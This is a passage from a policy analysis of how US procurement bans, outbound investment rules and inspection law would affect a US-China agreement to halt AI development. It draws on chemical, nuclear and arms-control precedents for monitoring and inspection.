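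The main purchase ban tied to the list is section 805 of the fiscal 2024 NDAA, which binds only the Defense Department. Since 30 June 2026 the department may not sign contracts with a listed company or a firm that one controls. From 30 June 2027 it also may not buy goods or services that include a listed company's products, even from another seller. Federal News Network's *DoD issues guidance as ban on Chinese companies takes effect* (2026) describes the first stage as barring defence contractors from working directly with listed companies, but the statute, reproduced in Wifcon's *Sec. 805. Prohibition of the Department of Defense Procurement*, bars only the department from doing so.

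Section 805 does not apply to components. Crowell & Moring (2024) call this a significant exception, because the ban applies only when a listed company made the finished product. The Pentagon could buy an American server with a CXMT memory chip without breaking section 805, but from December 2027 the same purchase would break section 5949.

A supplier that wants a waiver must show why it needs more time and submit a plan to phase out the Chinese products. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, asks for milestones and timelines on its page *NDAA Section 805 Inquiries*. This procedure suits a company that is slow to change suppliers, but it is a poor fit for a monitoring device because the device's Chinese parts would have to stay in place for as long as the agreement lasted.

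The Pentagon could instead take a company off the list if it found that the company no longer qualified. According to DLA Piper (2026), it announced a list without YMTC and CXMT in February 2026 but then withdrew it, and in June it published an almost identical list that included both. Beijing would welcome removals. It has restricted trade with dozens of American firms in response to listings, Federal News Network reports, and Alibaba has sued the Pentagon. But Congress named YMTC and CXMT in section 5949 itself, so removing them from the Pentagon's list would not lift the ban on their chips.

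### Chinese AI and supply-chain reviews

The fiscal 2026 NDAA also restricts Chinese AI. President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. It requires the Pentagon to remove from its systems any AI from DeepSeek, its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, or some other Chinese developers. Contractors may not use this AI to carry out defence contracts. The Secretary of Defense can allow exceptions for purposes such as research and testing.

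A cloud company can still offer DeepSeek's models to its other customers, because the ban covers only what the company uses for defence work. The ban could affect a Pentagon laboratory that wanted to repeat part of a DeepSeek training run to check a Chinese declaration, though an exception for testing would fit that case well. In June 2025 members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would put a similar ban on all executive agencies.

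Under section 514 of the January 2026 spending act, printed in the Congressional Record, the Commerce and Justice Departments, NASA and the National Science Foundation must assess the risk of spying or sabotage before they buy a computer system whose failure could do serious harm. They must consider whether the system was made or assembled by a company that China owns, directs or subsidises. To go ahead, the agency must have a plan to reduce the risks, find that the purchase is in the national interest, and report that finding to the Appropriations Committees. Unlike the Wolf Amendment, section 514 lets an official accept some risk in return for a benefit.

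Section 514 is a rider, so whether it continues depends on the next spending law. The permanent bans could also change through the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which was still unfinished in early December.

### A sealed box in a contractor's data centre

Suppose the two governments agree to use a sealed box, about the size of a small server, that sits between a group of AI servers and the network. It measures the servers' power draw and copies samples of their traffic. An American company assembles the box and supplies the processor. China chooses a CXMT memory chip and a Huawei network module, to be sure that at least those parts are not American. The box will go into a data centre in Virginia whose owner sells cloud services to the Commerce and Defense Departments.

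The Commerce Department would break section 889 by buying the box, because the box could not report anything without the Huawei module. From December 2027, the purchase would also break section 5949 because of the memory chip. Commerce might also need a section 514 review. If the Pentagon bought the box, sections 889 and 5949 would apply in the same way, but section 805 would not, since the Chinese parts are only components.

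Sections 889 and 5949 would probably still apply if an agency accepted the box as a gift from Beijing, because they cover anything an agency "obtains". None of these bans would stop the cloud company or an international inspectorate from buying the box with its own money.

**Installation.** Importing the Chinese parts needs no American export licence, though sending a faulty box back to China might. The Huawei module is a separate problem, even for a private buyer. Since 2022 the Federal Communications Commission has refused to authorise new Huawei network equipment for sale in the United States, and in October 2025 it voted to refuse devices that contain such modules. The Commerce Department can also block private deals in Chinese communications technology that it considers a security risk.

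A cloud company that uses a monitoring box containing a Huawei module could lose all its federal business under section 889. If an inspectorate owned the box and the company only housed it, the company could argue that it was not the user. That argument is weaker if the company's own traffic has to pass through the box, and few companies would rely on it with large government contracts at risk. Replacing the Huawei module with one from a Chinese firm that section 889 doesn't cover would remove the problem, unless the Secretary of Defense then added that firm to the ban.

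Under the proposed rule, Section 5949 would not apply if the box monitored only servers for commercial customers. If it monitored servers that ran the Commerce Department's cloud service, officials might decide that the service included the CXMT chip. The company would have to report a banned chip within 72 hours of discovering it. It could keep government work on separate, unmonitored machines, but Chinese officials would reasonably ask what those machines were doing.

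The ban on DeepSeek would matter only if the monitoring device used DeepSeek's AI, for example to classify traffic, and the cloud company relied on it to carry out a defence contract.

### Whose equipment both sides could trust

The bans have a sound security reason. The FAR Council warns that a hostile government has many chances to hide a back door or malicious firmware in a chip during production, and that the tampering is much harder to find once the chip is inside a finished product. A device that reads an AI data centre's traffic would be a very attractive target for such tampering.

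China can raise the same objection to a monitoring device made only of American parts. In 2023 its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from the American memory maker Micron. An all-American device would be easy to buy under US law, but China might not trust its readings.

One way around this is for each country to install its own device and compare the results. Only the Chinese device could raise a purchasing problem, and China could reduce it by choosing a manufacturer that none of the bans covers. The hosts could also limit what the Chinese device has access to. A clamp around a power cable measures the current without any connection to the data, and it probably falls outside section 889. But power readings give limited information about what the chips are computing. A Chinese device that read traffic would need access to the data, and the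 Americans would want to control every cable leaving the device.

An open design would let engineers from both countries look for hidden functions, but it would not remove the purchase bans, which depend mainly on who supplied the parts. A chip with a public design would still be banned if SMIC made it. Inspecting the design also would not show whether the factory had followed it. To check this, the two sides could order many identical boxes, take some apart at random and install the rest. If one box in five were rigged and they opened 20, the chance of missing every rigged one would be about 1%. This assumes that they could recognise a rigged chip, which is the hard part of the inspection.

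Manufacturers may not want to reveal their designs. Both chambers' fiscal 2027 defence bills would presume that the Pentagon has broad rights in technical data that its contractors deliver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) opposes this change. Under existing Pentagon rules, such rights allow the Pentagon to transfer the data to foreign governments. If the change became law and export controls allowed it, the Pentagon could perhaps show Chinese engineers a design over the maker's objection.

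Making the equipment in a third country would avoid most of the bans, provided that no covered Chinese firm made the parts or controlled the factory. But China would want to know who really controlled the manufacturer. For decades, more than 100 governments bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned. The most advanced chip factories outside the United States and China are in Taiwan and South Korea, and Beijing would not regard either as neutral. But sensors don't need the most advanced chips, so an older plant in Malaysia or Singapore might work, with American and Chinese engineers watching the production line.

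## Outbound investment rules and joint laboratories

If an American and a Chinese company jointly owned the plant in Malaysia, the American company would also have to comply with the outbound investment rules, which can treat a joint venture as an investment. The rules would apply in the same way to a jointly owned AI safety laboratory. The current rules would probably allow such a laboratory, but the Treasury's proposed rules would probably ban it.

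### From executive order to statute

President Biden started the programme on 9 August 2023 with Executive Order 14105. He declared a national emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in technology with military and intelligence uses. The only such country he named was China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The order covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. He relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions. The Treasury's detailed rules, Part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, took effect on 2 January 2025.

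Part 850 bans some deals and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others. The Treasury does not review deals one by one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Investors work out for themselves which rule applies and risk a penalty if they get it wrong.

Congress gave the programme a statutory basis in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), part of the fiscal 2026 NDAA. The Act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered sectors, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the covered countries. It will expire after seven years. Congress authorised $150 million to carry it out, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates to Outbound Investment Rule* (2026).

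Under the Act as Congress passed it, the Secretary of the Treasury "may prohibit" deals in the most sensitive technologies and must require notification of deals in less sensitive ones. Under the US Code, he must also require notification of any deals in the most sensitive technologies that he chooses not to ban. A Secretary who wanted to allow joint AI laboratories could therefore lift the ban by regulation, without a vote in Congress, but American investors would still have to report the deals.

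The Treasury must issue final rules by 13 March 2027. It published its proposal, Part 851, on 26 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. Part 850 stays in force until the new rules take effect.

### How the test works

An American who wants to work on a project with a Chinese partner has to check who each party is, what kind of deal they are making, and what technology it involves.

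The outbound investment rules apply only to US persons. A US company must also keep the foreign businesses it controls from making banned deals, so it cannot avoid the rules by investing through, for example, an Irish subsidiary.

The other party must be a covered foreign person. This usually means a Chinese citizen, company or government body that works on a listed technology, or a business elsewhere that is at least half Chinese-owned. Part 850 treats the Chinese partner in a joint venture as a covered foreign person simply because it takes part.

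The deal must be a covered transaction. Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) lists the current types:

- buying shares, or rights that can turn into shares
- lending money on terms that resemble ownership
- setting up or expanding operations in China that will work on a listed technology
- entering a joint venture with a Chinese party, if the US person knows that the venture will work on a listed technology or plans to
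- buying into a foreign investment fund that will probably put money into such businesses

Knowledge includes what the investor would have learned from a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", so failing to ask is no defence.

For AI, whether the technology is covered depends on its purpose and on how much computation went into training it. Part 850 bans a covered transaction if the Chinese party or the joint venture develops an AI system that meets any of these conditions:

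- its developer intends it for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use
- its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations
- its training took more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and used mainly biological sequence data, such as DNA

The US person must notify the Treasury if the system does not meet those conditions but took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. They must also notify it, whatever the size of the system, if the developer intends the system for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (looking for ways to break into a computer system) or the control of robots. Other AI systems are mostly outside the rules. A deal that would otherwise only require notification is banned if the Chinese party is on the Entity List or certain other US government lists.

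The notice is due within 30 days after the deal closes, so it need not delay the deal. A US person who breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. For wilful violations, Mondaq's *US Treasury Department Moves Closer To Implementing Outbound Investment Restrictions* (2024) lists criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. The Treasury's new proposal leaves out the criminal penalties. The Treasury can also force the investor to sell.

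On 7 October 2026, the Treasury announced its first penalty under the outbound investment rules: $200,000 against Amidi, the parent of the Silicon Valley start-up investor Plug and Play. A Chinese fund controlled by Amidi had put $92,500 into Noematrix, a robotics and AI company in Shanghai, without notifying the Treasury. The deal was lawful, and Amidi would have paid nothing if it had filed the notice. According to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring.

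### A joint venture for safety research

Suppose an American AI developer and a Chinese one each put $20 million into a company in Singapore that will study whether AI models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The American developer is a US person, and Part 850 covers joint ventures with Chinese partners anywhere, so the Singapore address makes no difference. How Part 850 treats the investment then depends on what the company develops.

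If a joint laboratory only tests models that other people have trained, it is probably not developing an AI system, and the American partner can go ahead without telling the Treasury. The same is true if the laboratory trains small models of its own for experiments, say with 10<sup>22</sup> operations each.

If the researchers decide that small models are too simple to deceive anyone and plan a training run of 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the American partner has to notify the Treasury. The company could just about afford a thousand Nvidia H100s, which would finish that run in around nine days at 40% of their top speed. If the researchers planned a run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the American partner could not lawfully enter the venture. The same chips would need more than two years for that run, so a laboratory of this size is unlikely to reach the banned level by accident.

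It is less clear how to count the computation when researchers substantially rework an existing model. If the total includes the original training, a project to modify DeepSeek-R1 would start well above the notification threshold.

A halt agreement would set its own limits on the same laboratory. The table compares the outbound investment rules with the halt limits that Scher and colleagues propose, for a joint venture with an unlisted Chinese partner and no military, surveillance or other listed purpose.

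| Operations used in training | Part 850 (today) | Part 851 (proposed) | Draft halt agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No duty | Ban | Allowed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> | No duty | Ban | Approval and monitoring |
| 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Notification | Ban | Approval and monitoring |
| 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> | Notification, or ban if mainly biological data | Ban | Prohibited |
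| Above 10<sup>25</sup> | Ban | Ban | Prohibited |

A laboratory that obeyed the halt would stay far below Part 850's general computing threshold for a ban, which is ten times the halt's ceiling. Its partner and research subject would matter more. If the partner were Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, the run of 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations would make the venture illegal. If the laboratory built an AI agent to probe computer networks for weaknesses, the American partner would have to notify the Treasury, whatever the model's size. Safety researchers build such agents to find out how much harm a hacker could do with a model.

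### What the Treasury's proposal would change

The proposed Part 851 would drop the AI thresholds and the tests of purpose, and would ban any covered transaction with a Chinese party that develops any AI system. The Treasury now calls AI systems "super intelligence" systems under an executive order of September 2026.

The proposal also defines development broadly. A company that "enhances or extends the capability" of someone else's model would count as a developer, according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). This includes building an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities routinely write harnesses.

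The only express exemption is for a company that uses an off-the-shelf system "strictly for internal, non-commercial purposes", which can include fine-tuning it. The laboratory in Singapore might try to claim this exemption, but it would have trouble qualifying if it gave its modified models or testing tools to the two governments, because that would be difficult to describe as internal use.

The partner's own business could also be an obstacle. Pillsbury's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions* lists joint ventures with a covered foreign person among the deals that the COINS Act covers. A Chinese AI developer would be a covered foreign person because of its own models. If the Treasury reads the Act this way, an American company could not form a joint venture with a Chinese AI developer even to test other people's models.

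National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) notes that the Act lets the Treasury set technical limits for both banned and notifiable AI deals, rather than requiring a flat ban. The Treasury said that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models" and that purposes have become harder to separate.

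This reasoning creates a problem for a halt agreement, because the draft by Scher and colleagues relies on a computation threshold and the Treasury leads the AI talks with China. If computation no longer shows which models are advanced, a country could stay below the threshold and still build a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues recognise this, so they also want to restrict research on better algorithms. The Treasury could still consistently reject thresholds for investment and accept one for a halt, because limiting computation can slow development even if it doesn't identify every dangerous model.

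### A laboratory with no shares

The two governments could pay for the laboratory themselves. For example, the Commerce Department and a Chinese ministry would split the costs, an American university and a Chinese one would provide the staff, and the work would take place in rented rooms in Geneva. Nobody would own shares, lend money or expect a profit.

The investment rules would probably not apply. A federal agency does not clearly fit the definition of a US person, which was written for individuals and companies. The American university is a US person, but it does research for a fee or a grant and acquires no stake in anything. When the Treasury first described the programme in August 2023, it said it did not intend to cover research collaborations between universities. According to National Law Review, the Treasury indicates in its new proposal that licensing, consulting and procurement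 contracts generally fall outside the rules. The training thresholds would matter only if there were a covered transaction. The laws on agency spending and federal grants would be a more serious obstacle.

The governments could still accidentally bring the laboratory under the rules. If they moved it to Shanghai and the American university leased the building and bought the servers, the university might be setting up operations in China that work on a listed technology. Part 850 covers setting up such operations even if no one buys shares.

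Another risk is that the partners begin to share ownership. If private companies joined and agreed to divide any patent income, the arrangement would start to look like a joint venture. National Law Review says that such collaborations need a separate analysis of their structure, particularly when they involve equity or something close to it. The simplest precaution would be for the governments to own the equipment and publish the results.

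### Exceptions and exemptions

Most of the exceptions are for passive investors. An American may buy publicly traded shares and may invest up to $2 million in a fund as a limited partner, who has no say in how the fund is run. An American firm may also buy out all the Chinese owners of a business. According to DLA Piper (2025), the COINS Act also exempts ordinary services connected with a deal, such as bank lending. None of these exceptions helps a joint laboratory, because its founders would want to help run it.

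The Treasury also proposes an exception for investments of up to $50,000. KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reports that the rule would apply only above that amount, but National Law Review says the exception covers only notifiable deals. On that reading, even a $10,000 stake in a joint AI laboratory would need another exemption, because the proposal would prohibit all AI deals.

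The national interest exemption is the most useful one for a halt. Under the 2023 order, the Secretary of the Treasury can exempt a transaction from the ban or the notification duty after consulting other agencies as appropriate. The proposal keeps this power and lets the Treasury attach binding conditions. The Secretary could, for example, approve a joint safety laboratory on condition that it trained nothing above 10<sup>23</sup> operations and let American officials see its records. Unlike the Wolf Amendment, the exemption does not require a finding of "no risk". As Secretary, Scott Bessent would make the decision, so the exemption should be easy to get if the President wants a deal.

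Section 6 of Executive Order 14105 exempts transactions that federal employees, grantees or contractors carry out as part of official government business from the prohibitions in the order and its regulations. The exemption would cover a council or inspectorate that the two governments set up under a halt agreement, and probably an American company that joined a laboratory under a government contract. It would not cover a company that formed a joint venture on its own initiative, even if it did so because it supported the halt.

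This exemption is less certain to survive the move from the order to the statute. The US Congress' *H.R.2246 Foreign Investment Guardrails to Help Thwart (FIGHT) China Act*, an earlier bill on the same subject, had similar wording in its section on sanctions. But National Law Review lists only two exemptions in the Treasury's proposal, for the national interest and for authorised intelligence activities. The intelligence exemption would not cover a laboratory that China helps to run. The Treasury could remove the doubt by adding a sentence on official business to the final rule.

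### Money, know-how and the effect of the rules

The main argument for the rules is that investors bring more than money. The US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) lists the other benefits as prestige, help with management, introductions to investors and talented staff, access to markets, and easier financing later. Export controls don't cover most of this help, because an American investor can tell a Chinese founder whom to hire without passing on any controlled technology. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told KSAT that capital can speed up militarily useful work just as surely as a transfer of technology can.

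In *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023), Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University found that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. The deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money those companies raised. The American share of that sum is unknown because many of the deals included investors from other countries. The figures also don't show how much advice came with the money or whether it made a difference.

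The effect of the rules since then is hard to judge. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months. The number might be low because the rules discouraged investors, because investors failed to report, or because American venture investment in China had already fallen steeply before the rules began. China also has plenty of its own capital, and DeepSeek, for example, grew with funding from its Chinese parent, High-Flyer.

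Critics disagree about whether the rules are too broad or too narrow. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the exceptions for passive investors still let American money support Chinese technology with military uses. It also reports that business groups worry foreign firms will take whatever American ones give up. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) describes the proposal's bans as unusually broad for this administration. Rhodium expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules, because European companies could otherwise make deals that American ones could not.

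Part 851 would address a real gap in the rules by making it harder for companies to escape them by moving abroad. In 2025 the American investor Benchmark Capital invested in Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders that had moved its legal home to Singapore. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury struggled to justify its review of that deal. Part 851 would cover companies that Chinese persons direct by contract or other means, and companies whose main business is in China, wherever they are headquartered. The Treasury could have made this change without banning deals with every small AI developer.

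### Which parts of a halt the rules affect

Talks, declarations and inspections involve no investment, so the current and proposed rules matter mainly for joint safety research. Even there, they matter only if private partners own a laboratory together or an American partner sets one up in China. A halt agreement could do without jointly owned companies, but AI companies have most of the advanced chips and many of the best researchers, and they might contribute more to a laboratory they partly owned.

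The rules could also affect monitoring equipment. Under the current rules, if an American and a Chinese company formed a joint venture to design a chip for a sealed monitoring box, the American partner would have to notify the Treasury, because Part 850 covers the design of even ordinary chips. Under the proposal, the Treasury would ban the venture if the Chinese partner or one of its affiliates were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. It would also ban joint ventures that develop photonic chips, which process light and might be useful in a tap on a fibre-optic cable. The partners could avoid these restrictions by working under a contract instead, with each company owning its own designs.

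The Treasury published its proposal about a month after the White House announced the AI dialogue with China. Congress left the bans to the Treasury's discretion, so American negotiators could offer to relax them in return for Chinese concessions on inspection. Beijing might not value the offer much because, as Rhodium Group notes, China is building up its own restrictions on outbound investment. A Chinese AI company might therefore need its government's permission to join the laboratory in Singapore.

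## How an agreement could be made lawful

Whether an agreement with China could lift these bars depends partly on its legal form. The President could ask the Senate to approve it as a treaty, ask both chambers of Congress to approve it by statute, or sign it on his own authority. The same text would affect existing law differently in each case.

### The order of legal force

Federal statutes and self-executing treaties rank equally, below the Constitution. (A treaty provision is self-executing if courts can apply it without a further act of Congress.) When the two conflict, courts apply the later one. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) calls this the "last-in-time" rule. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. An agreement that both chambers approve by ordinary legislation is called a congressional-executive agreement, and it also ranks with statutes. Either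 a self-executing treaty or a congressional-executive agreement could override most of the older restrictions.

A sole executive agreement, which the President makes without a vote in Congress, generally cannot override a statute. Courts have held that the statute prevails on subjects that the Constitution assigns to Congress. In 1953, for example, a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement with Canada on seed potatoes because Congress had already set a different procedure for limiting farm imports. Export controls also regulate foreign trade, so a President could not override the Export Control Reform Act by signing an agreement with China. He would seldom need to, because the Act lets his officials rewrite the rules and grant licences.

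A sole executive agreement may prevail over a statute if it concerns the President's own powers or a practice that Congress has long accepted. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the agreement that ended the Iranian hostage crisis, although it suspended American companies' claims against Iran in US courts. The Court relied heavily on Congress's long acceptance of such settlements. A President could hardly make that argument about scientific cooperation with China, which Congress has repeatedly restricted.

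Treaties have limits too. The Senate can consent on condition that a provision is not self-executing, and the older law stays in force until Congress changes it. The President cannot give such a provision the force of domestic law on his own. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts carry out a treaty obligation that was not self-executing. Mulligan also cites lower courts that have said no treaty can authorize public spending or create a crime without a statute. A treaty alone would therefore probably not lift the Wolf Amendment's limits on OSTP's spending, or let prosecutors charge a data-centre manager who locked inspectors out.

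The last-in-time rule can also work against an agreement. Congress re-enacts the Wolf Amendment every year, so if it approved a halt in 2027, the version of the amendment in the 2028 spending act would be the later law. The amendment's exception wouldn't solve this, because it covers only activities that Congress authorises after that year's spending act. Congress would have to address this in the approving statute or add an exception to the amendment each year.

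### A sample agreement, sorted

Suppose the two governments sign an agreement that covers all five tasks, from talks to shared research. The table sorts 17 measures under American law as it stood in early December 2026. The times are rough estimates that assume the President wants each measure to go ahead. "Uncertain" marks entries on which lawyers could reasonably disagree.

| Measure | Status | Deciding law | Who can act | Likely time |
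|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury, State or Commerce officials hold talks | Lawful now | Wolf Amendment, whose main prohibition does not cover these departments | President | Days |
| The Treasury sends an incident notice without secrets | Lawful now | Trade Secrets Act, for company details | Treasury | Hours |
| Chinese civil servants count chips at a commercial site | Lawful now | Export Administration Regulations | The site's owner, by consenting | Weeks |
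| American officials count chips in China | Lawful now | Export Administration Regulations | Commerce, if China agrees | Weeks |
| A private data centre installs a Chinese power sensor | Lawful now (uncertain if the owner has federal contracts) | Section 889 | The site's owner | Weeks |
| A university tests methods with a Chinese university on an NSF grant | Lawful now (uncertain if OMB's rule becomes final) | NSF's grant terms | NSF | Weeks |
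| Companies jointly own a laboratory that trains small models | Lawful now; the proposed rules would require an exemption | Outbound investment rules | Treasury | Immediate now; months under the proposal |
| OSTP joins the talks | Lawful with certification (uncertain whether Congress can require it) | Wolf Amendment | Head of OSTP | Five to eight weeks |
| The United States declares military and intelligence chips | Lawful with permission, except for Restricted Data | Secrecy laws and Executive Order 13526 | President | Weeks |
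| Chinese inspectors study unpublished chip designs | Lawful with a licence | Export Control Reform Act | Commerce | Up to three months |
| PLA officers inspect a Defense Department data centre | Lawful with approval (uncertain) | Section 1201 | Secretary of Defense | Weeks |
| Chinese citizens enter closed weapons areas at Livermore | Lawful with a waiver for each person | Fiscal 2025 NDAA | Secretary of Energy | Two to three months |
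| A federal contractor uses a network tap with a Huawei module | Lawful with a waiver (uncertain, because communications rules also apply) | Section 889 | Director of National Intelligence | Months |
| Inspectors enter a site against its owner's wishes | New legislation | Fourth Amendment; no statute provides for entry | Congress, then a judge | A year or more |
| Washington gives Beijing a full list of company-owned chips | New legislation (uncertain, because consent or existing rules may cover part) | Trade Secrets Act | Congress | A year or more |
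| Chinese inspectors enter the Pantex weapons plant | New legislation (uncertain) | January 2026 spending act | Congress | The next spending act |
| Agencies pay for years of joint work on sensors | New legislation | Constitution's appropriations clause | Congress | The next spending act |

The measures that are already lawful would be enough for a trial at one willing company's data centre in each country. But several require the owner's consent, which a company hiding a training run would presumably refuse. Most of the measures that need legislation would let inspectors look for cheating without relying on companies to volunteer.

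A year is probably an optimistic estimate for new legislation. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the act that opened private American plants to inspection until October 1998, and the first of those inspections took place in 2000.

### Chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit ordinary chemical factories. Congress had to reconcile these inspections with the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and did so in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. The Act is the closest American model for inspecting privately owned data centres.

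1. The inspectorate tells the State Department which plant it wants to visit. For a routine inspection, the government must pass written notice to the owner within six hours, or as soon as possible after that.
2. The government asks for the owner's consent. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason".
3. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government applies for an administrative warrant. It does not have to show that anyone has broken the law, only that the plant is subject to inspection and that the inspectorate chose it properly. The judge must then issue the warrant promptly.
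4. For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects cheating, the government needs a criminal search warrant. That requires probable cause, meaning evidence that a search is likely to find a violation.

A person who blocks an authorised inspection faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, and anyone who does so knowingly also risks up to a year in prison.

Routine inspections of declared data centres could work in much the same way. The criminal warrant would be a serious obstacle at undeclared sites, because the evidence of a hidden training run might be a satellite image or an intercepted message that American officials do not want to show a judge. In a delay of a few days, an operator could not easily move 10,000 chips but could delete the records of what the chips computed, which takes only minutes.

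Inspectors may look at anything in the plant that bears on compliance, but they may not see financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the Convention requires it. They also may not send samples to a laboratory abroad. The government must keep the business information it collects confidential, but may pass it to the inspectorate and other member states as the Convention provides. An official who deliberately leaks it can go to prison for up to five years.

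Congress also let companies sue the government if an inspector stole their secrets. Once a company makes a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. If the inspector's home country directed the inspector, the United States can then sue that country to recover what it paid the company. A foreign government that knowingly helps to leak secrets faces US sanctions for at least five years.

If Congress copied these rules for AI unchanged, the exclusion for research data would keep inspectors from seeing the logs of a training run, which are research data by any ordinary definition. Inspectors need those logs to repeat part of the run. The facility agreements in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act would work better. Each one specifies which areas, computers and records inspectors may examine at a particular plant. The plant's owner can help prepare for the negotiations and,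 as far as possible, observe them. A similar agreement for a data centre could let inspectors see its training logs but not its customer files.

Another provision bars the government from making a company give up a constitutional right related to inspections as a condition of a federal contract or any other federal benefit. For an AI agreement, Congress would have to decide whether the government could write consent to data centre inspections into its cloud contracts with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Even if it could, those contracts would not cover companies without federal business.

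The Act also lets the President refuse any inspection he decides may threaten national security. If China adopted the same clause, it could refuse to open any data centre it did not want Americans to see.

### Nuclear sites and missile bases

Congress gave even more weight to secrecy when it let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into more American nuclear sites. The Additional Protocol gives the agency more information and wider access than its ordinary agreements with governments do. The United States signed its version in June 1998, and Congress passed the implementing act in December 2006. According to the findings in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation*, the United States was not obliged to join, because the nonproliferation treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state. It joined to encourage countries without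 nuclear weapons to accept the same inspections.

Under the U.S. Code, the government may not declare to the IAEA any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of "direct national security significance", and the IAEA may not inspect such sites. Inspectors receive no classified information or Restricted Data. American officials must accompany them at all times, and the President must arrange counterintelligence and related assessments of the inspected sites at least every five years. Congress receives the list of sites 60 days before the IAEA does, with a certification that every agency with a security interest has examined each site.

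This arrangement works because nobody relies on the IAEA to find out whether the United States has nuclear weapons. Under a halt agreement, China would have to be able to find out whether the United States was training forbidden models, including at El Capitan or in a Pentagon data centre. If every such site were excluded, Beijing would certainly notice the gap. Negotiators could borrow the escorts and the reviews, but they would need to allow limited access to military sites instead of excluding them completely.

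New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is an example of how a treaty can give inspectors limited access to military sites. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. The two sides exchanged lists of inspectors beforehand, and either could object to a name. Inspectors were protected from arrest, much as diplomats are. They could count the warheads on a missile, but the host kept the warheads covered so that inspectors couldn't see the design.

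The two countries also exchanged detailed data twice a year and notified each other whenever a missile or bomber moved or changed status. Neither could publish the other's more sensitive details, such as site diagrams, unless both agreed. China might agree to declare its data centres on the same terms. The American public would then have little way to check what its government had received, though members of Congress could see it.

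Most New START inspections took place on government property, so they raised few questions about warrants or trade secrets. This makes the treaty a better guide to inspecting the Pentagon's data centres than private ones such as Microsoft's. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Under an AI halt, even a few months without inspections could be long enough to train a new model.

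### The 1985 nuclear agreement with China

The closest case with China is the civilian nuclear power agreement that the Reagan administration signed in July 1985. American companies needed it to sell reactors and fuel to China. It was implemented in March 1998, almost 13 years after President Reagan submitted the text to Congress (Kan and Holt 2007, *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*).

Congress did not reject the agreement. The U.S. Congress, in *Public Law 99-183* (1985), said that it favoured the text, but forbade any export under it until the President had sent Congress a report on China's nonproliferation record and certified three points:

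- The arrangements for exchanging information and visiting sites were "designed to be effective" in ensuring peaceful use.
- China had given more information about its nonproliferation policies, and was not breaking the American law that cuts off nuclear trade with countries that help others to build weapons.
- A promise to consider certain Chinese requests favourably, such as requests to reprocess fuel, left the United States free to refuse them.

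After the certification, exporters had to wait for another 30 days of continuous congressional session.

The two governments settled most of the inspection question fairly quickly. In June 1987, 18 months after Congress acted, they initialled a memorandum on information and visits. It gave American officials the right to make on-site visits to confirm how China was using everything supplied under the agreement, for as long as the items stayed in China. The side notes on confidential business information did not follow until October 1997.

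The rest of the delay had more to do with China's conduct. Throughout the 1980s, American officials suspected China of helping Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and required a further certification that China was not helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. In 1995, a Chinese state company sold a Pakistani laboratory magnets for machines that enrich uranium.

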